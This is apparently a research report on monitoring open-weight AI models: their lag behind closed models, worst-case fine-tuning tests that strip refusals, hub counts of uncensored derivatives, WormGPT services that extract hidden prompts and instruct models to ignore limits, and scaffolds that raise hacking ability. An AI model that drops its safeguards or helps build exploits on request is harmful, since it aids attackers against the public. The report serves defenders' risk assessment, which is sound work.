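The estimated lag depends most on whether the tests are public or private. One analysis of 17 benchmarks put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can raise a model's score on a public test without making it much better at anything else, either by training on the questions, by accident or on purpose, or by adjusting the model until its score improves.

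CAISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2. Z.AI had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on that test than even the older Opus 4.6. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. Scores that close to the maximum can't separate two models well, whether or not the questions have leaked.

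Private tests can also underestimate open-weight models. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.AI's published scores.

The lag looks longer than it is when testers do little to draw out the full capability of open-weight models. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on mathematics were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommends. Neither institute fine-tuned GLM-5.2 to see how much more it could do, though a determined attacker might.

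*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. If someone can train that ability back in, tests of the released version understate the danger.

Open-weight models probably lag the labs' best work by longer than Raschka's and Epoch's figures, which count only models with public scores. A lab may have a closed model for months before customers can use it. The longer lag gives defenders extra time only if labs tell them about unreleased models.

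An average over many subjects can also miss a jump in one of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend on the cyber index, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The jump was in exploiting known flaws, and Epoch found it much less clear that the model was better at finding new ones. An open-weight model could make a similar jump while its general score barely moved, so anyone watching for warning signs needs to measure the lag separately for each dangerous capability. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to anything else.

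### From the data centre to the desktop

Home users face a further delay. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which is the memory of about 44 top-end 32-gigabyte graphics cards. Most home users have to wait for a smaller model that is equally good.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI "within a year or less". That year is counted from when the first model, usually a closed one, reaches a given level. If large open-weight models reach it in three or four months, models that run on home computers could take up to eight or nine months more.

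The estimate is old for a fast-moving field, but one more recent model fits it. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 35 billion weights, which take up about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. In February 2026 it scored 144.9 on Epoch's general index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. This is only one example, the score is uncertain, and a general score doesn't show whether a small model has kept a particular dangerous skill.

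The extra delay gives less protection than it seems to, because criminals don't need to own the hardware. They can rent it or pay a hosting company for each request, as AISI's prices show. A hosting company may at least be able to spot misuse and close the account.

### Turning the lag into planning time

The lag can serve as the first part of the formula for usable warning time if we treat the closed model's release as the first sign and assume that wide misuse begins the day an open-weight model matches that model. This assumption is pessimistic because attackers need time to adopt a new tool.

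GLM-5.2, released 131 days after Claude Opus 4.6, matched it on CAISI's cyber tests. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. If testing the closed model took equally long and defenders needed 90 days to fix the software at risk, they would have 19 days to spare (131 − 22 − 90). CAISI didn't publish its findings until 17 July, and a defender who had to wait that long for publication would have only 10 days to spare.

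The result is very sensitive to the lag. Defenders finish 92 days early if the lag is 204 days, as it was between Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2, but 48 days late if it is 64 days, as Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 64-day lag is for general ability, and the same model's cyber lag was more than twice as long. Even so, a team that must finish on time should check whether its plan would work with a 64-day lag.

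Testers who wait for the open weights have no lead time, because the 22 days begin when anyone can already download the model. They can start earlier if the developer first offers the model on its own servers. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. They could run only a small set of tests, but these showed that the model was stronger than GLM-5.2 and much weaker than the best closed models.

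Defenders can also start work before any open-weight model gets close to the frontier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could look for flaws in important software. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Some of that increase may reflect the large sums spent on searching rather than a better model. Those organisations found the flaws months before an open-weight model matched Mythos 5, which was only modestly stronger than Mythos Preview.

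## Finding fine-tuned models and testing the worst case

The estimates of lag describe open-weight models as released, but anyone with the weights can train a model further to remove its refusals or improve a dangerous skill. A developer can estimate how dangerous this could make the model by doing the training itself before release. After release, watchers have to find the modified versions that other people publish and decide which few to test.

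### How a worst-case test works

The tester first chooses a domain, because training that improves one dangerous skill may not improve another. The tester then decides how much money, expertise and data the imagined attacker has. A result for a hobbyist with one graphics card is weak evidence of what a well-funded company could do. Next, the tester trains the model as extensively as that attacker could, tests it for dangerous capabilities, and compares its scores with those of other models. The comparison with closed models shows whether the trained model has reached a level that labs already treat as dangerous, and the comparison with open-weight models shows how much of that capability the attacker could have downloaded anyway.

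Measuring the model after each change shows where its gains come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released model scores 5 per cent on a biology test because it refuses most of the questions. It scores 40 per cent after the tester trains away the refusals, 46 with a web browser, and 49 after extra training in biology. Of the 44 points gained, 35 reflect ability the model already had, 6 came from the browser, and 3 came from the biology training. All 44 matter to someone deciding whether to publish the weights, but only the last 3 suggest that a specialist could make the model much better than the original.

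### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a fine-tuning test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a published test like this from before its release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss in biology and cyberattack. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third area it tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. The company assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

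The team began by training away the model's refusals. It then refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests held up.

For biology, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and let the model search the web. Earlier OpenAI models had done much better on biology tests when they could use a browser. The training material included laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for the model to find, because this was the skill where it was furthest behind human experts.

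The comparison models were OpenAI's o3, with its refusals removed, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
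| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

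The largest gain was on Gryphon Free Response, but it is easy to misread because the released model scored zero by refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model passed the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. On ProtocolQA, where refusals weren't the obstacle, the fine-tuned model stayed below the expert baseline of 54 per cent despite the extra training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lifted refusals and the browser.

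For cyberattacks, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The model could use a command line and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions. The team reserved a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

This training achieved very little. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and remained below o3's. The team also tried five simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model did not use it in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4 per cent.

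Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misreading the output of tools and giving up on promising ideas too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but that many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

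OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High", the level at which, for example, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned model's scores on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, but not substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

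OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models it was compared with. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little to the existing danger. But the study therefore didn't measure the worst case for the models already available.

The result was not a true upper limit either, because the scaffolds were simple and the training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to compare a new model both with the latest competing models and with a fixed level of danger, because small advances can add up over several releases.

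### METR's review of the method

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's plans and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counts eight as implemented, including five of the urgent ones, and considers the remaining urgent one partly addressed.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests METR considered, so this one seemed likely to decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, so it corrected the test and reran every model. It also added the protocols with planted mistakes to the training, in response to another recommendation.

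METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High. The company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. This is a serious weakness because outsiders can examine the scores but can't check whether they support the conclusion.

The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

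METR excludes one case that matters a great deal for monitoring. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own research and then publish the new weights for anyone to build on. The start-up would intend no harm and might never test for any, but it could train the model on the specialist data that an ordinary attacker lacks.

### What later models have done to the result

The 2025 finding is a poor guide to what someone could build from an open-weight model now. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide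 margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development without objecting. An attacker gains nothing by training away refusals for work that these models already do on request.

The cyber result is the most outdated. The fine-tuned gpt-oss couldn't finish even an easy simulated network without hints, whereas Kimi K3, with no fine-tuning by the testers, completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The networks differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that Kimi K3's test network had a deliberate route for the attack and no penalty for commands that would set off security alerts.

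The reason for the improvement matters more than the score. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model kept track of a long attack, read its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. These are largely the general skills that gpt-oss lacked, and Wallace and colleagues blamed that lack for how little their cyber training helped. Specialist training might therefore add more to a model like Kimi K3 than it did to gpt-oss, though only a new fine-tuning test could show that. Kimi K3 still solved none of the problems in Irregular's harder set.

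A worst-case test would be especially useful for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it would show how much effort it takes to restore the exploit-writing ability that Moonshot weakened.

### Larger models have more to unlock

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for estimating part of the worst case more cheaply. The software compares a model with a copy whose safeguards the tester has removed, without trying to teach the model anything new.

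The toolkit combines two measurements. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model gets right. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. Then

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with them

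Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama 3 family with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. Compliance was usually below 5 per cent with safeguards and up to 95 per cent without them. If we assume 5 and 95 per cent for both sizes, the gap in accuracy times compliance between the versions with and without safeguards is 0.50 for the smallest model (0.55 × 0.95 − 0.55 × 0.05) and 0.77 for the largest.

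The larger model has a wider gap because it knows more. The difference in knowledge between the two models is also greater than these figures suggest, because guessing among four answers gets 25 per cent right on average. With a correction for guessing, the small model knows the answers to about 40 per cent of the questions and the large one about 80 per cent.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern, but two families are too few to establish a general rule. The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, which may be too pessimistic. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a confident but wrong answer doesn't help an attacker. One of the two methods that Dombrowski and colleagues used to remove safeguards also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage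 points.

A small gap can mean that the safeguards are hard to remove or that the model has little relevant knowledge, but it can also mean that the model had no working safeguards. GLM-5.2 would show almost no gap on SaferAI's tasks because it already complied with all of them. For someone watching open-weight models, the score without safeguards is therefore more important than the gap.

### What a model hub reveals

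Most published derivatives appear on a model hub, a website where people upload and download models. The main hub is Hugging Face. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), its records for each model include the uploader's name, the date, the number of downloads, the model's general task and a set of tags. Many uploaders also write a description that names the parent model, the training data and the intended use.

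A watcher can use the parent tag to list a model's declared descendants. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open-weight models, does this and records download totals every day, since the website doesn't show how they have changed. It leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people have converted to run on their own computers. These exclusions make sense for measuring popularity, but someone looking for danger should keep both groups, because a new model starts with no downloads and the converted copies are the ones most people can run.

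Uploaders fill in these records themselves and often leave them incomplete. Testing every model instead would take too long. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had 700,000 language models in June 2024 and estimates that each would take at least ten minutes just to install. At that rate, one computer would need more than 13 years to install them all.

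Lin and colleagues looked for links between models instead. If a model's record lists a parent model without safeguards and a training set full of harmful answers, the model probably lacks safeguards too, even if its description doesn't say so. They mapped 17,104 models and their training data, labelled a small part of the map by hand, and had a program infer the rest. It identified 11,598 models as "uncensored", meaning that they lacked proper safeguards against harmful content.

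The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these models, and all were uncensored. With a sample that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent, or roughly 400 models, but that is low enough for a first search. The test doesn't show how many uncensored models the program missed.

### What the counts mean

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026, counted 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards and, separately, 8,164 compressed or converted copies. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

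The two studies differ mainly in what they counted. Lin and colleagues included copies and models that never had safeguards. Their most alarming figure, more than 19 million downloads, is for Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safeguards. Adding the originals, copies and merged models in the 10a Labs study gives about 12,200, close to the earlier total. The studies used different periods and definitions, so the similar totals don't show that growth has stopped. The 10a Labs figures also rely on a single pass by an AI classifier, with no check against human judgement.

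Production of original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a new tool made removing safeguards much easier. But the number of applications had started to climb in mid-2025, before the tool came out, so a burst of uploads is a poor measure of use. 10a Labs links the rise in applications to software that made the models easier to install.

About 41 per cent of the models in the study have between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many home computers. If the Safety Gap Toolkit's finding holds more widely, most of these have a much smaller amount of dangerous knowledge to unlock than a large model does. A watcher with limited time should look first at the few derivatives of the most capable parent models.

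The copies make removal difficult. One account that had published 936 of them has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that other copies of those models are still in circulation. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to five other hosting platforms. But three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so anyone who follows a few uploaders can see many of the models that are about to become easy to run.

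### Tracing a derivative to its parent

A parent tag may be missing or false, so researchers have developed ways to identify a model's parent from its weights. Developers normally start training from random weights, and two models trained separately end up with weights that don't match. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If three weights in a parent are 0.12, −0.40 and 0.33, the same three in a fine-tuned version might be 0.13, −0.39 and 0.33, while an unrelated model might have −0.21, 0.05 and 0.48. Over billions of weights, such a close match can't be a coincidence.

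Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use this kind of evidence to judge whether two models have a common origin. Other researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone. Testers can use these methods without the developer's help, but they must have both sets of weights.

A developer can also add a watermark to identify the model later. Some watermarks are faint patterns in the weights. Others are unusual responses to a secret prompt, which a tester can look for even when a seller offers the model only as an online service. Casper and colleagues say it is still difficult to make a watermark that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. Comparing weights also fails for distilled models, whose weights don't come from the model they imitate.

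Tracing a model to its parent doesn't show what the model can do, but it saves work by showing which existing test results apply. If testers have already tested the parent with its refusals removed, a derivative whose maker only removed the refusals should score about the same and doesn't need a full test. A derivative trained on new specialist data does need a test, and the fair comparison is with the parent after its refusals are removed.

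### WormGPT, a new name for ordinary models

In mid-2023 a seller on a hacking forum began offering WormGPT, a chatbot that would help with crimes such as writing fraudulent emails. The seller shut it down that August after press attention, but others reused the name.

In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two later versions that sellers advertised on a criminal forum. He got the chatbots to disclose their hidden instructions, which indicated that one ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The sellers had mostly added instructions telling the models to ignore their usual limits. The evidence can't rule out some extra fine-tuning of Mixtral, but it gives no reason to think that either version could do more than the model it ran on.

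Criminal AI tools seem to be commonly built on existing models. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 criminal AI services that identified only eight underlying models. 10a Labs likewise found that the malware generators and hacking tools in its collection were "not novel models" but applications built on existing weights.

A watcher should record which model a criminal service uses and pay less attention to the brand. If an existing service quietly switches to a model as capable as Kimi K3, its customers get a much better tool under the same name.

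### Signs worth watching

No single sign on a model hub is reliable, but several justify a closer look.

| Sign | Why it may matter | How it misleads | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a training environment for a hazardous skill | Others can use its tasks and automatic scoring to train a model | Defenders need the same exercises, and training may add little | Does a model trained on it improve on different tasks? |
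| A small derivative beats its parent on a hazardous test | It may have gained a real skill | It may simply refuse less, have better tools or have seen the questions | Retest both without refusals, with the same tools and new questions |
| A specialist company publishes a heavily retrained model | It may contain rare data and expertise | Most such work is legitimate and has narrow uses | What did the new data teach the model? |
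| Uncensored copies of one model multiply | More people can run it | Automatic conversion creates many copies that few people use | How capable is the parent, and are applications adopting it? |
| Criminals advertise a new AI service | It shows demand and perhaps a new supplier | The seller may have renamed an ordinary model | Which model does it run on? |

OpenAI's experiment shows how the first two signs can mislead. Someone who saw only its collection of cyber challenges, or only its biology scores before and after training, could have mistaken either for a breakthrough.

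The third sign produces far fewer alerts, but each one deserves more attention, because a company that spends months preparing unusual biological data may add a capability that thousands of uncensored uploads do not. The watcher can also often ask the company what it tested, which isn't possible with an anonymous account.

### Private fine-tunes

The main blind spot is modified models that nobody uploads. UK AISI points out that people can run these on private systems beyond monitoring, so the derivatives on a hub may be a poor guide to the most dangerous ones in use.

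Worst-case testing partly makes up for this, because it estimates what a private group could build even if nobody finds the group. How likely such a model is to exist depends on the kind of training. Casper and colleagues say that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, getting past its safeguards might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Defenders should therefore assume that private copies without safeguards exist from about the day a developer publishes the weights. If they count their usable warning time from when the first uncensored copy appears on a hub, they will overestimate how long they have.

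It is less certain that private fine-tuning will produce a model much more skilled than its parent. Building one takes specialist data, expertise and money, and OpenAI's attempt shows that the gain can be small even with all three. But that attempt used a 2025 model with weak general skills, so defenders need new worst-case tests whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

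## Measuring what scaffolds and hobbyist agent projects add

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone who has both versions can compare them. A scaffold is ordinary software written around a model, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Someone can add one to a model that testers have already judged harmless and run a system that nobody has tested. People publish far more scaffolds than a watcher could test, so it helps to know how much a scaffold can add to a model's capabilities and which projects deserve a closer look.

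### How a scaffold improves a fixed model

Tools let a model act and observe the results. If a shop's website keeps losing orders, a model without tools can only guess why from the code, but one with a browser can place an order and observe the failure. A scaffold can also check each attempt automatically and return failures to the model for another try, which helps most in long tasks.

Large jobs get easier when the scaffold splits them up. Several copies of a model might each read one section of a long contract, while another copy checks their notes for contradictions. A scaffold can also combine different models, since one model may catch a mistake that another makes every time.

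*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured several scaffold features separately. The researchers gave two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 200 finished programs to run and study, and asked them to write new code that behaved the same way. In a very simple scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 per cent. Better tools for handling files added 4.6 points. Helper copies of the model with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program with the original, added 5.9 points.

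Some features lowered the score, including helpers with broad roles such as design or testing. Another feature, which shortened the record of earlier work to save money, lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points, probably because it discarded details the model needed later.

All the features together added 7.4 points, largely by making the model explore more sensibly. On one program, the agent ran the original 133 times in the simple scaffold and passed a quarter of the tests, while in the full scaffold it ran the original 43 times and passed 68 per cent. So a long list of features is a poor guide to how much a scaffold adds.

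### Compute-equivalent gain

Seven points on one test may be worth more than twenty on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does as well without the scaffold as the original does with it.

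LATS is a scaffold that has a model propose several next steps, test the resulting code, reflect on what failed and follow the most promising branch. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did slightly better than GPT-4 given only a few worked examples in its prompt. Outside estimates put the training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

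LATS tried five options at each of up to eight stages and called the model twice for each option, so a problem could take about 80 times as much computation to answer (5 × 8 × 2). The scaffold uses more computation when the model runs in place of more training, and laws that count only training compute don't count that extra computation.

Sometimes no larger model does as well as the scaffolded one, so researchers have to extrapolate. On questions that require facts from several web pages, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to about 400 times as much training compute (10^(39/15)). Davidson and colleagues consider this estimate very uncertain because they based the trend on only two models.

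The measure works badly for the agents that matter most here. A bare language model can't break into a network, however much computation its developer uses to train it, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds on the same agent task instead. A huge measured gain can also mean only that extra training barely helps on that test.

Cost per success is often more useful to a watcher:

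cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose a plain scaffold succeeds 40 per cent of the time at $2 an attempt, and an elaborate one succeeds 60 per cent of the time at $6. A success costs $5 on average with the plain scaffold and $10 with the elaborate one, so an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed would choose the plain one. The elaborate scaffold is a real advance only when attempts are limited or the plain one never succeeds.

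### Do stronger models gain less?

A common objection is that scaffolds only make up for a model's weaknesses, so they will matter less as models improve. If so, hobbyist scaffolds will become less worrying, and a lab's simple tests will better show the most its model can do.

Repairing bugs in real software fits this pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of research on agents, lists scores from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. High scores have less room to rise, but that doesn't explain the whole change, because the odds of success also varied less. The odds with the best scaffold were about 2.3 times those with the worst for the older model, and about 1.3 times for the newer ones.

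Hu and colleagues also saw the gain shrink on bug repair when they compared a simple scaffold with OpenCode, a full commercial-grade one. The pattern reversed when the task was to build a whole program. Weaker models couldn't use OpenCode's extra features reliably, while the newest ones gained a lot.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the objection directly on GAIA, the set of practical questions on which Auto-GPT had failed. Starace first published a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, then ran five closed models in three scaffolds. But on the harder questions, the choice mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the test.

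The table gives the number of points that the scaffold added, or for GAIA the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

| Task | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs, public leaderboard | 13.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.5 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Repairing harder bugs | 6.0 (Qwen3-Max) | 2.7 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Rebuilding a whole program | No reliable gain (older Qwen models) | 8.8 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
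| GAIA, harder questions | 22 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 28 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The GAIA row is the least reliable. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and the simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two. If the excluded runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points, and the weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, has the largest gap, at 20. For GPT-5.5, the scaffold made a difference of only 6 points. The results don't support the idea that stronger models reliably gain less from scaffolds, but they also don't show that stronger models generally gain more.

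The objection therefore seems right for short tasks that developers have trained their models on heavily, and doubtful for long, open-ended ones. An attack across a whole network is much more like a long, open-ended task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes the link between model size and scaffold gains as contested. It also cites a comparison of six free scaffolds in which the choice of scaffold changed one small model's score by up to 44 points.

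A scaffold that fails with today's models may work with a better one. Hu and colleagues found such turning points in both model families they tested. Anyone watching for warning signs should keep old scaffolds for dangerous tasks and rerun them with each strong new model, as well as try new scaffolds on old models.

Strong models can now write scaffolds for weak ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by other models raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 48.8 to 76.3 per cent. All 57 attempts beat the model without a scaffold. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini did better on all four tests than the larger GPT-5.4 did without one.

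Some of that improvement came from shortcuts. One test had a regular pattern that could be coded into a scaffold as a rule, and the small model's score on it was nearly perfect. Real attacks are rarely so regular. Still, someone could rent a powerful closed model for an afternoon to write a scaffold, then run it for months with a small model on a private computer, so the closed model's developer could notice only during that afternoon.

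### Two cheap models against an expensive one

Combining models can matter even when the scaffold does very little. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on penetration testing (authorised hacking) with ten practice targets, including a shop, a bank and a camera. To get full marks on a target, a model had to find its security flaw and exploit it without help.

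DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse overall than GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, but it approached the targets differently. When Lebovic took the better of the two results for each target, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7. A full run cost $3.57 with V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus, about 36 times as much.

Combining scores this way is fairer for hacking than for an exam, because an attacker can usually see which of two attempts worked and use that one. But the pair had twice as many tokens as Opus, and a second Opus run might have put Opus ahead again. Ten targets are also too few to show that the two sides were equal.

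The gain from combining models depends on how much their successes overlap. If two models each break into five of ten targets, together they might break into anywhere from five to ten. Running one model twice usually adds less than running a second model, because it tends to fail on the same targets.

Average scores don't show this overlap. Twenty open-weight models form 190 possible pairs, too many to test one by one, but a watcher who keeps each model's result on each task can find promising pairs without running new tests. The models in a pair still have to be capable enough. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash completed none of the ten attacks, and its predecessor V3.2 made no real progress on any of them.

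### AISLE's claim to beat Mythos

AISLE, a security company of a few dozen people in Prague, has made the boldest claim for scaffolds. Stanislav Fort argues in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company's system, using models that anyone can get, matches and sometimes beats Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding unknown flaws in software. He doesn't claim that it matches Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

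Fort compares the work to finding lost keys in a huge building. A genius might guess the right room, but a hundred competent people can search them all. He points out that Anthropic also used a scaffold with Mythos. The scaffold ranked a project's files by how interesting they looked, ran many copies of the model on different files, and filtered the results.

His evidence consists mainly of credits in public security notices. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, the notices credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of those five. AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three flaws in FreeBSD, the operating system Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos.

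The best test was on curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. On 24 August, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's security tool could find nothing more in the code. AISLE then submitted 29 reports (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Within days, curl's security team accepted six as security flaws, all of low severity.

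This is much better evidence than a company's own benchmark. Stenberg announced the other tools' result before AISLE had produced its own, and curl's maintainers decided which findings counted. The flaws were also previously unknown, so they couldn't have been in any model's training data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, said he was seeing the same pattern in Linux.

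It is weaker evidence that the scaffold made the difference. AISLE hasn't published a comparison of its chosen model with and without the system around it, and outsiders don't know how long each tool searched. Public credits also miss flaws that a company has found but not yet disclosed. AISLE also had the advantage of familiarity with curl, which was already using its product, according to an earlier AISLE announcement.

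AISLE also has a commercial interest. It sells code audits, it chose which contests to publicise, and the AI company Cohere bought it in November 2026. But the six flaws were real, whatever its motive for announcing them. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* noted that, even without such a model, researchers could already find many of the flaws Mythos was finding.

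An earlier AISLE test deserves less weight. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tried smaller models on flaws that Anthropic had already publicised. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, and a tester who picks out the right piece has already done most of the searching.

### OpenClaw

Unlike AISLE, a company with specialist staff, OpenClaw began as one programmer's side project. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It is a free personal assistant that runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps, and can read files, run programs and use online accounts. It became popular in late January 2026, and within days more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub.

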